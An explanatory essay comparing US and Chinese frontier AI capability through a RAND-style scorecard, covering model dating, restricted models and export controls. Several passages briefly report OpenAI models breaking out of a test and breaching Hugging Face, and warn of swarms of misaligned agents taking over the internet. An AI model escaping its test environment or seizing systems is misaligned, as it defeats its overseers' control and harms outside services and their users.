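# Comparing the frontier AI capabilities of countries and laboratories with a common scored framework

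## What is being compared, and why

A scored comparison of AI capabilities is a way to work out whose AI models are ahead, at which kinds of work, and by how much. Governments, research institutes and AI companies make these comparisons, most often between the United States and China, but also between rival companies in one country.

These comparisons nearly always involve language models. A language model is a program that has learned from a vast body of text to continue whatever text it is given, which lets it answer questions, write software or work through a proof. An AI agent is a language model with tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and software that lets it act, look at the result and act again. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as mathematics problems with known answers, or faulty programs with checks that only a correct repair will pass.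 A frontier model is more capable than any model released before it, either worldwide or, as in "the Chinese frontier", by one country's developers.

The comparison covers the models that each side had on a chosen date, called a snapshot. All the models get the same tasks under the same rules. Each kind of ability is a category with its own score, typically cyber, software engineering and mathematics. The scorecard is a table of categories against dates that shows who leads and by how much. RAND, an American research institute, has used this kind of table to compare armed forces. Evaluators decide whether to add up the categories only after filling in the table, and there may be good reasons not to.

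### Inputs, capability and use

People who ask which country is ahead in AI may have inputs, capability and use in mind at once. The scorecard measures only capability, which is what a finished model can do in a test. Inputs are the chips, money, researchers and electricity that developers need to make a model. Use is what happens after the model is finished, from downloads and revenue to effects on an economy or an army.

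Investment, electricity supply, model capability and use need not all favor the same country. Kyle Chan's 2026 testimony to a US House committee, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, gives figures for all four. American companies were far ahead on investment. Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI across three years, while Microsoft alone spent about $80 billion in 2025, and Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned $650 billion for 2026. The US was behind on electricity, since China added more than 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025. Chinese models trailed the American frontier by "several months or more". Each country led on a different measure of use. Many Chinese developers release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, and downloads of Chinese models had passed those of American ones on Hugging Face, the main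 public library of AI models. American companies, which mostly sell access instead, earned far more.

Writers switch between capability and other measures within a few lines. CEPA, the Center for European Policy Analysis, supports its claim that China is narrowing the gap with leaderboard positions for two Chinese models, a price comparison (28 cents for output that costs $25 elsewhere), a patent count and a forecast that Huawei could meet half of China's demand for computing power by 2028. Only the leaderboard positions bear on capability. CEPA does conclude that the winner depends on what one measures, and it ranks Ukraine first in battlefield adoption.

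Inputs are easier to count than capability, but they can be a misleading measure of it. The usual choice is compute, the processing power of a developer's chips, which Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, calls the most important ingredient of a frontier model. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* reports a calculation by the think tank IFP that the top American laboratories have roughly 16 times the compute of the Chinese ones, which should put them about 13 months ahead if capability grows with compute as it has in the past. That is nearly double the average lag of about seven months that the research institute Epoch AI finds, though estimates of the lag conflict. IFP attributes most of the difference to distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. It thinks distillation shortens the Chinese lag by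 about 6.5 months, but ChinaTalk admits that the evidence for this figure is thin.

The compute gap between American and Chinese AI depends on whose chips are counted. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the ratio at 9 to 1 between the two countries, but at only about 3.5 to 1 between one leading American laboratory and a Chinese counterpart. Both figures can be correct, so anyone citing a compute gap has to specify which owners it compares.

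A country's AI capability is also a poor guide to how much use it gets from AI. Lennart Heim, who worked on compute at RAND, forecast in *Chinese AI Will Match America's* (2025) that Chinese models would draw level within the year. They did not, but his main argument still holds. He compared AI systems to remote employees. The number an economy can employ depends on how many chips it has to run them, so a country with ten times the compute can put ten times as many to work, even if each one is no better than its foreign counterpart. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* attributes the opposite bet to Chinese planners, who would accept models a year or two behind, build them into robots, drones and missile targeting, and win while the smarter American models answer queries in data centres.

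People sometimes choose a model for a quality other than ability. In 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test and breached Hugging Face. CEPA recounts that the cleanup required a capable model with relaxed safety limits, and that the one that worked was GLM-5.2, from the Chinese laboratory Z.ai.

### A country's score is its companies' score

Governments hardly figure in these comparisons as makers of models. "American capability" means the capability of the best models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and a few others; "Chinese capability" means that of the best from Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai and their rivals. Written out, for a category *k* and a date *t*:

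country's score(*k*, *t*) = the highest score in *k* among all the models its companies had by *t*

A country's scores may describe a combination of capabilities that no single model has. If one American company has the best model for cyber work and another has the best for mathematics, the American column takes its cyber score from the first and its mathematics score from the second. A single release by one company can also change a country's score immediately.

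A comparison of laboratories replaces "its companies" with one company and keeps the same dates, tasks and scoring rules. Both kinds of gap can be measured in months. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in November 2026 that the leading American laboratories are usually a few months apart at most, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months. If that is right, the gap between two American companies can be around half the lower estimate of the gap between the two countries, and a comparison of countries that picks the wrong American company will be badly off.

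The word "had" in the formula also raises a difficulty, because Epoch dates a model from its public release. ChinaTalk points out that Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their strongest models to themselves for months, while Chinese laboratories seem to release theirs quickly. It therefore adds two months to the American lead, a figure that is its writer's personal estimate.

### Who wants the answer

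Since 2022 the United States has restricted the sale to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them, and the size of the American lead in AI seems the natural measure of whether these export controls work. Testifying for Anthropic before a Senate committee in December 2025, Chhabra (2025) treated chip controls as a means to that lead and faulted the Biden administration for not moving fast enough to "maintain and extend America's lead in AI".

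A gap in model scores is weak evidence about the controls, however, because a short lag today is compatible with both effective controls and widely evaded ones. Heim compares compute to factory equipment: a firm with few production lines can still make one flagship product, but it cannot make many cheaply for everyone. The controls could badly limit the volume of China's AI output while its benchmark lag stayed small, since one good model is enough for a benchmark. Chan adds that Chinese laboratories have kept close through efficient engineering, smuggled chips, computing power rented abroad and distillation, and that the controls may speed up the development of China's own chip industry in the long run.

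Government testers also compare models to learn what dangerous things each one can do and how well its safeguards hold. These testers include the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, and the British AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Chan told the committee that CAISI and others have found that Chinese models lag in basic safety features such as resistance to jailbreaking, meaning tricks that get a model to ignore its rules. When testers find a dangerous ability in a closed American model, an estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones suggests how long it will be before an open-weight model has the same ability.

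Companies quote the lead for their own purposes. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the habit to 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting American work on facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. Since then, by its account, technology firms have used the race with China to argue for export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation. Some of them surely believe the argument, but their interest in making it still matters, particularly when the person quoting the figure runs one of the laboratories in the table.

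### The lead as a limit on slowing down

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) makes the most ambitious use of a lead estimate so far. It argues that AI has advanced much faster since roughly the summer of 2026 because AI increasingly helps to build the next generation of AI, and that the Hugging Face break-in showed what a swarm of misaligned agents will do. Amodei fears that a similar swarm could take over the entire internet within six to 12 months. The paper proposes "pacing", in which companies keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, and let outside evaluators confirm that they are. Amodei argues that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the risk.

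Amodei argues that companies in democratic countries can slow down for safety work only by as much as they are ahead, because beyond that "(unpaced) CCP-associated projects will pull ahead" (CCP is the Chinese Communist Party). *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejects an outright pause partly for the same reason, that authoritarian states must not build AI first.

By Amodei's own numbers, the extra year or two is at least as long as the whole lead, if the lead is six to 12 months. In November 2026 Anthropic delayed the start of training its next model by at least six weeks, which would use up between a ninth and a quarter of the lead if everyone else in the United States did the same. This is why the plan also needs tighter export controls to lengthen the lead, and eventually coordination with China. Those two measures conflict. According to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at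 Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), China's foreign ministry called Amodei's warnings "fearmongering", and a state newspaper described the essay as a "Cold War playbook". President Trump draws the opposite lesson from the lead. Kumari's *AI slow down* (2026) quotes him as saying "Whoever wins AI wins", and on that view the United States has no lead to give up.

The subtraction also assumes that the follower's speed does not depend on the leader's, which ChinaTalk disputes. Chinese laboratories gain by following closely behind, because they can distil American models, copy proven methods, and buy training data months later at a fraction of the price. Suppose this gives them about six months of progress. If American companies then delayed each model's release by an extra six months, Chinese laboratories would lose about six months of new models to learn from, and the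 gap might barely change. Restricting American companies' compute would reduce the lead, though probably not eliminate it. This reasoning is plausible, but it depends on the same uncertain estimate of how much distillation helps.

Parrack thinks the American advantage that matters is compute, and that months are the wrong measure. More compute speeds up research, though with diminishing returns: a 3.5-fold edge for one laboratory might make its research about 1.9 times as fast, which is close to the square root of 3.5. A laboratory that gave up some of its lead for safety could therefore win it back. Compute is also needed to run AI. If China has 1 unit of compute and the United States has 9, and China and one American laboratory each spend 0.5 on research, the United States has 8.5 left for running AI in the economy and the military, 17 times China's 0.5. This argument depends on the export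 controls holding and on American laboratories preventing the theft of their models, and Parrack says the laboratories are not on track to stop a state from stealing them.

### How large a lead would be enough

In December 2026, Zilan Qian, a research scholar at the institute GovAI, raised a different objection to the idea of the lead as a budget. Several people in Washington had told Qian that stricter controls would put the United States further ahead and so make it more comfortable with pacing. When Qian asked how far ahead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. Judging by the policies on offer, the implicit answer was "the larger, the better". Amodei, too, wants the lead "as large as possible". Unless someone sets a threshold, no measurement can show that it has been reached. Qian notes that Epoch's index of general capability has consistently shown Chinese models well behind, yet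 the talk of China catching up has continued.

In an early 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, according to Xataka's *El CEO de Anthropic avisa*, Amodei proposed that the United States use export controls to hold a two-year lead and devote part of that time to safeguards. In November 2026 he estimated the lead at six months to a year. The two-year figure was a target for the controls, whereas Qian was asking for the point at which slowing down becomes acceptable.

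The rest of Qian's argument concerns claims that mix capability with inputs and use, which Qian calls the "but China" bundle. People cite China's talent, electricity and data, all inputs, as signs that its models will catch up. Or they concede that America leads at the frontier but argue that China is better in areas such as commercialisation, open-weight usage and diffusion, so an American slowdown would give China the advantage. Qian disputes the input claims. Prominent researchers have gone home to lead Chinese laboratories, but of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and power does not make up for missing chips. Only about 1.1 percent of web content is in Chinese, so both sides learn mostly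 from the same Western internet.

Qian's case is strong as an objection to counting inputs as capability, but weaker if it means that inputs do not matter. The reply on electricity, that chips are the bottleneck, itself appeals to an input. Inputs help to forecast where the lead will be in two years, and Parrack's argument depends on one. But they do not change today's score, and adding a country's power stations to its models' benchmark results gives a total that measures neither its power supply nor its models' capabilities.

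In *The Race to What?*, Stefan Bauschard (2026) asks Amodei which capabilities a lead would be in, how large it would be, and how long it would last. A scorecard can answer the first two questions for each category, and repeated snapshots can help answer the third. Bauschard also asks how a marginal advantage on a frontier model becomes military domination. Benchmark scores can't settle that question because it is about how the models are used.

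## The design as RAND used it for armed forces

Military analysts have long asked Bauschard's question of how an edge in capability becomes an edge in war. One of the fullest public attempts to answer it is *The U.S.-China Military Scorecard* (Heginbotham, Nixon and colleagues, 2015), a study for the US Air Force that assessed how American and Chinese forces would fare against each other in ten kinds of military operation. Heginbotham and colleagues used only public sources. They took most equipment numbers from a standard yearbook, *The Military Balance*, and tried a range of values where a weapon's performance was unknown.

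### The table and its grades

The table's snapshot years are 1996, 2003, 2010 and 2017. The baseline is 1996, when China fired missiles into the sea near Taiwan, the United States sent aircraft carriers, and Chinese military spending began a long rise. The study came out in 2015, so the 2017 column is a projection.

Every year appears twice, once for each of two hypothetical wars. In one, China invades Taiwan, about 160 km from the Chinese coast, and the United States intervenes. In the other, China occupies an island in the Spratlys, a group in the South China Sea about 940 km from the Chinese coast, and the United States tries to eject it. Both scenarios have rules. In the Taiwan war, for instance, American forces may fly from bases in Japan, China may strike those bases, and the Americans may hit nonstrategic targets on the Chinese mainland. The two wars are deliberately similar. In both,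 China tries to take territory it claims, so a difference in the results mostly reflects distance.

The ten rows are the categories:

- Chinese attacks on American air bases
- the contest for control of the air
- American penetration of Chinese airspace
- American attacks on Chinese air bases
- Chinese attacks on American ships
- American attacks on Chinese ships
- American attacks on Chinese satellites
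- Chinese attacks on American satellites
- cyberwar
- nuclear stability

Calculations or simulations support seven of the rows. There was too little public data to do the same for cyberwar and the two satellite rows, so the team relied on judgment.

Nine rows share a five-step scale: major US advantage, US advantage, approximate parity, Chinese advantage and major Chinese advantage. A side has the advantage if it can "achieve its primary objectives in an operationally relevant period" while the other would have trouble doing so. That period is mainly the first three weeks of the war. A grade therefore reflects whether a side could achieve its objectives in time, not how many more aircraft it has.

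The nuclear row, unlike the others, records how confident each country could be that enough of its weapons would survive a surprise attack for it to retaliate. Both can be confident at once, and the world is safer if they are, so neither is scored as ahead. The United States is rated high in all four years, and China is rated low through 2010 and medium for 2017.

### One category through four years and two wars

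The first row, Chinese attacks on air bases, shows how the team got from weapons to grades. Kadena, on the Japanese island of Okinawa, is the closest American air base to the Taiwan Strait. It has two runways, each about 12,000 feet long. A fighter needs an undamaged strip 5,000 feet long and 50 feet wide, so an attacker has to cut each runway in two places, which makes four cuts. Each missile scatters 82 small bombs that crater the surface. In one worked case a single missile has an 84 percent chance of making a cut, and two missiles have a 98 percent chance. Two missiles at each of the four points would therefore ground the fighters with this probability:

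0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 ≈ 0.92

Repair crews then fill the craters, the attacker fires again, and the length of the closure depends on how many missiles China has left.

In 1996 and 2003 China had too few conventional missiles that could threaten Kadena. By 2010 it had an estimated 36 to 72 suitable ballistic missiles, and 36 would have grounded the fighters for four days. For 2017 Heginbotham and colleagues projected 108 to 274, enough for 16 to 43 days if China fired them all at Kadena. These are the grades:

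| Chinese attacks on air bases | 1996 | 2003 | 2010 | 2017 (projected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Major US advantage | Major US advantage | Approximate parity | Chinese advantage |
| Spratly Islands | Major US advantage | Major US advantage | US advantage | Approximate parity |

China has the same missiles in both rows, but losing Kadena would hurt the United States more in a war over Taiwan. Kadena is 770 km from the middle of the Taiwan Strait, while Andersen, the American base on Guam, is 2,870 km away, so closing Kadena would cripple the air defense of Taiwan. From the disputed island in the Spratlys, the distances are 2,200 km and 3,330 km. American aircraft would already be flying a long way there, and the United States would need fewer fighters and could use airfields in the Philippines, some of them beyond the range of China's main missile of this type. Grading by missile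 count alone would have produced one grade for both wars in 2010 and another in 2017, and each would have been wrong for at least one of the wars.

But the day counts depend heavily on the assumptions that repairing a cut takes eight hours and that three-quarters of the missiles get through. If repairs took four hours and only half the missiles got through, a 36-missile attack would ground the fighters for 0.6 days instead of four. A color in a summary chart doesn't show this dependence, and the team asks readers to interpret the grades only in the context of the full analysis.

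### Why RAND did not count weapons

According to RAND's press release for the study, *China's Military Modernization Increasingly Challenges U.S. Defense Capabilities in Asia* (2015), much of the earlier attention had gone to total inventories and individual weapons, not to how they would perform in a particular conflict. The United States was far ahead on totals, with a 2015 defense budget of $560 billion, roughly four times China's official figure, and ten full-sized aircraft carriers when China was still readying its first.

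Force totals don't show how much of each force can reach the fight. American forces have commitments around the world, whereas China can prepare mainly for wars near home. China had 39 air bases within 800 km of Taipei, while the United States had one major base at a comparable distance.

In the contest for control of the air, the ratio of aircraft shot down to aircraft lost does not mean much unless one also knows how many days are available and where the aircraft can land. In the case with the heaviest American losses, a 21-day campaign over Taiwan in 2017, the United States loses 78 aircraft in air combat and shoots down about 13 for each one lost. The grade for 2017 is still approximate parity. To win within 21 days, the United States would need 2.8 to 4.1 wings of fighters, or about 200 to 300 aircraft, which would begin to stretch the capacity of bases in the region.

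Cases like this one led to the study's central finding that China was not close to matching overall American military power but did not need to match it to dominate its immediate surroundings.

Some commentators added up the grades to declare a winner. A commentary in Asia Times (2016) took the 16 conventional comparisons for 2017, counted at least parity for the United States in eight and a clear advantage in six, and concluded that China loses in almost all scenarios of military confrontation. That conclusion doesn't follow, because there are only two scenarios and parity is not a Chinese defeat. The Diplomat's *China-US War Over Taiwan and Spratlys* (2015) correctly counted two Chinese advantages and four cases of parity in the 2017 Taiwan war. For the Spratlys, it counted six US advantages and four cases of parity, but only nine rows use the scale. The sixth advantage must be the nuclear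 row, where neither country leads.

Even a correct count of the categories in which each side has an advantage would not show who would win. Heginbotham and colleagues note that China, as the attacker, would need an advantage in nearly every category at once, while the United States could defend successfully with an advantage in only a few.

### Criticism

McNaugher (2016), in *The U.S.-China Military Scorecard and China's Military Power*, reviewed the study together with a book by Roger Cliff and called both excellent. Cliff examined the Chinese military's doctrine, training, leadership and organizational culture, which RAND mostly left aside, to judge whether it could use its new weapons to their full capacity. He concluded that China's organization had not kept up with its ambitions, and reduced its presumed effectiveness in the simulated wars by 20 percent. The result was slightly better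 for the United States, which together with Taiwan could stop an invasion without striking the mainland. McNaugher calls Cliff's approach "a necessary corrective" to military analysts' desire to count things.

RAND's team had anticipated part of the objection. They applied a modest discount to Chinese fighter pilots, who flew fewer hours and trained less realistically, and otherwise erred on the side of caution. They acknowledge that this may overrate China, especially in 1996, and so may understate how fast it improved. Their defense is fair, since a flat 20 percent is also hard to justify as a measurement. Cliff reached a broadly similar view of the balance from mostly different evidence, which supports their case.

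A more serious weakness, which the study acknowledges, is that the grade in one row does not affect the grades in the others. The air combat grade leaves out missile attacks on American bases, although the first row shows how damaging they could be. As a result, the 2017 grade of parity over Taiwan probably overstates the American position. The team kept the rows separate so that readers could follow and check each one, and discussed the connections in prose.

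### What carries over to AI

Heginbotham and colleagues were writing about armed forces, so each part of their design needs its own justification before anyone uses it for AI.

The case for scenarios is as strong for AI as for air combat. If one model scores 80 percent on a benchmark and another scores 74, the six-point gap, like the 13-to-1 ratio, does not show what the first model makes possible. A shared scenario is one concrete task that all the models attempt under the same rules, such as breaking into a simulated company network before a deadline. It shows whether the difference between the models matters for that purpose. If both nearly always succeed, they are level for that purpose, whatever their benchmark scores. RAND's choice of two wars that differ mainly in distance is also worth copying. An evaluator could set the same break-in twice, once with a small computing allowance and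 once with a large one, and the change in the grade would show how much the allowance matters.

The finding that China need not catch up also has a counterpart in AI. A model behind the frontier can be good enough for a particular job, or better suited to it, as the Chinese model GLM-5.2 was for the cleanup after the Hugging Face break-in. China's military advantage came from being close to the fight, which has no equivalent in an AI test. A trailing model can instead draw level when the task does not need the best model.

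Separate scorecards are just as useful. RAND calculated that between 1996 and 2010, the time for which American attacks could close the Chinese air bases opposite Taiwan rose from an average of eight hours to between two and three days. Over the same years, America's own bases became much more vulnerable. An average of the two trends might show little change, and a commander reading it would miss both the improved weapon and the base that needed better protection. A country's AI models could likewise pull ahead in mathematics while falling behind in cyber, and a government worried about attacks on its networks needs to see the cyber score by itself. RAND's nuclear row is another reason to keep categories apart. Some properties, such as how well a model's safeguards hold, are not a race, and adding them to a tally of leads repeats the mistake of The Diplomat's sixth advantage.

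The seven-year intervals between RAND's snapshots suit armed forces, which replace their ships and aircraft over decades, but they are too long for AI. If the American lead in AI is six to 12 months, as Amodei estimates, the two countries could change places several times in seven years, and even annual snapshots could miss a reversal. AI snapshots have to be months apart, and at that spacing a few weeks' difference in how an evaluator dates a model can change who is ahead.

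The words "American" and "Chinese" also mean something different in an AI scorecard. RAND used them for armed forces under government control, including Chinese forces that China could use against the United States. An AI scorecard uses them for companies, which may sell access to their frontier models abroad or release them as open-weight models, so Americans may be using Chinese models as well.

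The biggest difference is that AI models do not usually fight each other. RAND assessed each side's ability to do something while the other side tried to prevent it, so the missiles aimed at Kadena have to get past American defenses and do damage faster than American crews can repair it. In an AI comparison, each model normally takes the test alone, and the evaluator compares the results afterward. An evaluator could have one model attack a network while another defends it, but this would not work for skills such as mathematics, which involve no opponent.

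This difference helps AI evaluators, who can give a model the actual task, change the settings and run it again, whereas nobody can stage a war over Taiwan to check RAND's calculations. An AI scorecard can therefore use measurements where RAND had to use estimates, as long as the evaluator does not treat a good test result as proof that the model will succeed in real use.

### Projected snapshots

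Even the short projection behind the 2017 column involved a lot of guesswork. For the medium-range missiles that threaten Kadena, Heginbotham and colleagues started from an estimated stock of 60 to 192 in 2015 and added two years of production, at 24 a year for the low figure and roughly 40 a year for the high one, which gave the range of 108 to 274. The high end is two and a half times the low end, but the grade of Chinese advantage holds even at the low end, because 108 missiles would be enough to close Kadena for more than two weeks.

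The RAND team also had to decide which unfinished weapons to include. They left out the J-20, a Chinese stealth fighter then in testing, because they expected too few to be available by 2017. They included the S-400, an air-defense system that China was reportedly buying from Russia, although they thought it unlikely to be operational in time. Both choices are defensible, but another team could easily have made the opposite ones.

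Projecting AI capabilities is harder than projecting missile forces. A two-year projection would cover two to four times the whole lead that Amodei estimates. Analysts can extrapolate from missile factories' production records, and a missile's range does not double unexpectedly between batches. A new model's abilities are much less certain until someone has trained and tested it. Heim's 2025 forecast that Chinese models would draw level within the year was wrong even over that short a period.

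A projected AI snapshot should therefore extend only a few months ahead and give a range for each category. It should also look different from the measured columns. RAND's summary chart uses the same colors for its 2017 forecast as for its 1996 findings, so a reader who sees only the chart could mistake one for the other. AI forecasters have an advantage over RAND's team because they soon find out whether they were right. Once the projected date arrives, evaluators can test the models that exist and publish the measured scores beside the projected ones, along with the error.

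## Fixing the date and choosing the models

Before evaluators can test the models that exist on a given date, they have to decide when a model counts as existing. That could be when training ends, when the developer's staff begin using the model, when a few chosen customers get access, when anyone can use it or, for an open-weight model, when the developer publishes the weights (the trained parameters). These dates can be months apart, so the choice can determine whether a model counts toward its country's score.

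### When a model counts

The end of training is the date closest to when the ability first exists, but it is hard to use. Developers seldom announce it, and there may be no clear end, since they keep adjusting a model after the main training run. They seldom disclose the first day of staff use either. That would be the best date for measuring how much a laboratory's models help its own research, because staff may work with a model for months before customers do. ChinaTalk adds two months to the American lead to account for this delay, but that figure is a guess, and outsiders have little to replace it with.

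Most comparisons date a model by its public release, which anyone can check, but even that date can be ambiguous. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. On June 16, Artificial Analysis (2026), a testing company that combines several benchmarks into one Intelligence Index, ranked Fable 5 first with 60 points but noted that it was unavailable. The best available model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, with 56. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the same day, and it later scored 51. The American lead over GLM-5.2 was therefore nine points if a model counts from its release onward, and five if it has to be available on the day.

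Open-weight models have two release dates. Moonshot AI opened its Kimi K3 model to paying customers on July 16 and planned to publish the weights by July 27. The first date matters to someone choosing a model to work with, but someone worried about misuse needs the date the weights are published, because from then on people can run the model on their own machines and remove its safeguards, and Moonshot can't withdraw it.

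Testing a model between those two dates can make the results less complete and less certain. The British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 in that period for the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Because of the way Moonshot hosted K3, they ran only some of their cyber tests. They based their estimate of its overall cyber ability on a single benchmark, and the estimate has a wider margin of error than their estimates for other models.

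Counting models as open-weight before their weights are published can also change the result. According to ITHome's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026), a Chinese news report on the index's October revision, Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46 while its weights were still a few days from publication. The best models with published weights scored 32, and the overall leader, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 58. Open-weight models therefore trailed the frontier by 12 points if Kimi K3.1 Pro was included and by 26 if it was not.

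No single date suits every question, so an evaluator should record every known date for each model. Readers can then rebuild the snapshot using the date rule that fits their purpose.

### The models that stand for a country

Once the date is fixed, evaluators must choose models to represent each country. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) defines a frontier model as one with a higher estimated capability than any earlier model released by developers from the same country. It estimates capability using item response theory, a method from exam design that places test-takers and questions on one scale.

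Under this rule, a model can be a frontier model and still be far behind the world's best. When CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, it found that the model was the most capable from any Chinese developer but still lagged behind the leading American ones. The rule also prevents a cheap, weak release from making a country appear to go backward. CAISI draws these weaker models as open circles on its charts and fits the trend line only to models that set a new record.

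A trend line through record-setting models does not show how many companies are working at the frontier. CAISI remarked that a growing number of Chinese companies were building models at their country's frontier, but the line would look the same if one company had set all the records.

Measurement error adds a small distortion. If a model sets the record with a lucky score, a slightly better model that comes later and gets an unlucky score can be left off the line. A country that releases more models has more chances of a lucky record, so the rule makes it look slightly stronger than it is.

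CAISI's rule also differs from the formula that takes a country's best score in each category. In the July results, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 on PortBench, a test of rewriting programs in another programming language, and DeepSeek's older V4 Pro scored 43.8. The difference is well within the margin of error, but under the formula China's software score would still come from V4 Pro, even if GLM-5.2 were the Chinese frontier model overall. CAISI partly addresses this by estimating cyber capability separately, so a model can set a record in cyber without setting one overall.

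### Counting a model that few people can use

CAISI's July results show how much a comparison can depend on one model. They include Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which only selected organizations could use at the time. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known flaw in part of the Chrome browser into a working attack, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 40.7 and Mythos Preview scored 57.2. The table compares GLM-5.2 with the American models on this and three other benchmarks.

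| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | Best public US model tested | Mythos Preview | Gap, public models only | Gap, Mythos Preview included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 21.4 | 40.7 (GPT-5.5) | 57.2 | 19.3 | 35.8 |
| CTF-Archive (hacking puzzles) | 39.3 | 70.5 (GPT-5.5) | 65.6 | 31.2 | 31.2 |
| PortBench | 41.7 | 78.0 (GPT-5.5) | 80.1 | 36.3 | 38.4 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 75.3 | 87.1 (Opus 4.8) | 89.6 | 11.8 | 14.3 |

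Counting restricted models nearly doubles the American lead on ExploitBench. The standard error on each score is about one point, so chance cannot explain a 16.5-point difference. On the other three benchmarks, counting them changes the gap by less than three points, and on the hacking puzzles it changes nothing, because GPT-5.5 beat Mythos Preview. The choice therefore matters far more for a scorecard on writing attacks than for one on software engineering.

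CAISI has not always used the same criterion for choosing models. In its May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, it captioned the chart as covering each country's most capable "publicly released" models (CAISI, 2026), but the July caption omits "publicly released." Readers comparing the two charts to see whether the gap is growing should first check which American models each includes.

Even the 40.7 for GPT-5.5 doesn't describe what the public could do with it, because CAISI ran its capability tests on American models with their system-level safeguards off. These safeguards are filters around a model that block dangerous requests, and they are on in the public versions. GLM-5.2, by contrast, never refused on the ten ExploitBench tasks that CAISI used to check safeguards. A snapshot of what an ordinary user could get from each country's models might therefore show a gap much smaller than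 19 points in this category.

Including restricted models also favors the United States. CAISI could test Mythos Preview because an American company gave it access. It tested Z.ai's and DeepSeek's models by downloading their published weights, so it could not test anything those companies have kept back. If ChinaTalk is right that Chinese laboratories release their best work quickly, the bias is small, but nobody outside those laboratories can be sure.

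The same problem arose within days. Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) compared K3's claimed performance with Fable 5. Anthropic had built Fable 5 on Mythos 5, reportedly the strongest model at cyber tasks. It offered Mythos 5 only to a small group of companies that maintain critical infrastructure, so a July snapshot of only public models would have left out the model that mattered most for cyber. The simplest remedy is to publish both gaps and label them, as the table does.

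### Deciding whose model it is

CAISI assigns a model to the country where its developer is based. Researchers from Tsinghua University founded Z.ai in Beijing, and the company is still based there, so its models clearly count as Chinese, even though its shares trade in Hong Kong and investors elsewhere may own some of them.

A company with Chinese founders, headquarters in Singapore, American investors and rented servers in Malaysia would be harder to assign to a country. The founders matter for a study of where talent goes. The servers matter for judging export controls, because Chinese laboratories rent computing power abroad, as Chan told Congress. For a comparison of national capability, the headquarters is probably the best single test, because it usually determines which government can give the company orders or stop it from releasing a model.

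The location of the computers is an especially poor test of which country an open-weight model belongs to, because other organizations can run the model on their own servers. CAISI, for example, ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, on its own cloud servers.

Derived models are also hard to assign to a country. If an American company downloaded GLM-5.2, trained it further and released the result, the new model would be American by the wording of CAISI's rule. At present this would not affect the overall American score, which much stronger closed models determine. But in a comparison limited to open-weight models, where Chinese developers lead, it could credit the United States with a Chinese achievement. Distillation could cause the opposite error. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reports that the United States has accused Chinese developers of "industrial-scale distillation",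 which, if true, would make part of a Chinese score an American achievement. An evaluator can't divide a score between the two countries without knowing what the developer trained on, so it is better to credit the whole model to its developer and note the allegation.

Companies also move and change owners. If an evaluator updates the nationality of old models whenever that happens, past snapshots will change even though the models are the same. Assigning each model a nationality once, as of its release date, prevents this.

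### Kimi K3 from third place to ninth

A snapshot with a fixed date and set of models is correct for its day but may not stay informative for long. Four companies launched frontier models within eight days in July 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026). SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 came out on July 8, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 followed within two days, and Kimi K3 came out on July 16. Six laboratories then had a model above 50 points on the index, up from two in early June.

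K3 scored 57, and Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked it third in the world, behind Fable 5 and the strongest version of GPT-5.6 (Sol). The day before, the best Chinese model on the index had been GLM-5.2 with 51, nine points behind Fable 5. K3 cut the gap to three points. By August 6, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 led with 63, which widened the gap to roughly six.

By mid-September K3 was ninth, behind newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI, as ABC News reported. Its fall from third may overstate how far Moonshot fell among laboratories, because the ranking counts models and some companies have several. If the eight models ahead of K3 all came from those four companies, Moonshot was still fifth among laboratories. For a comparison of countries, only the gap between the best American model and the best Chinese one matters.

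Artificial Analysis also revised the index between July and mid-September, with a patch in August and version 4.2 on September 4 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). K3's two ranks therefore came from different tests. Without K3's score on each version, nobody can tell how much of its fall was due to better competitors and how much to the new tests.

### When the index changes

The effect of a revision is easiest to see in models scored both before and after it. Artificial Analysis launched version 4.1 in June 2026, giving more weight to agentic tasks and dropping an instruction-following test on which the best models no longer differed. The April scores below come from Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), and the June scores from the announcement of version 4.1.

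| Model | Country | April 2026 | June 2026 (version 4.1) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | US | 60 | 55 | −5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | US | 57 | 46 | −11 |
| Kimi K2.6 | China | 54 | 43 | −11 |
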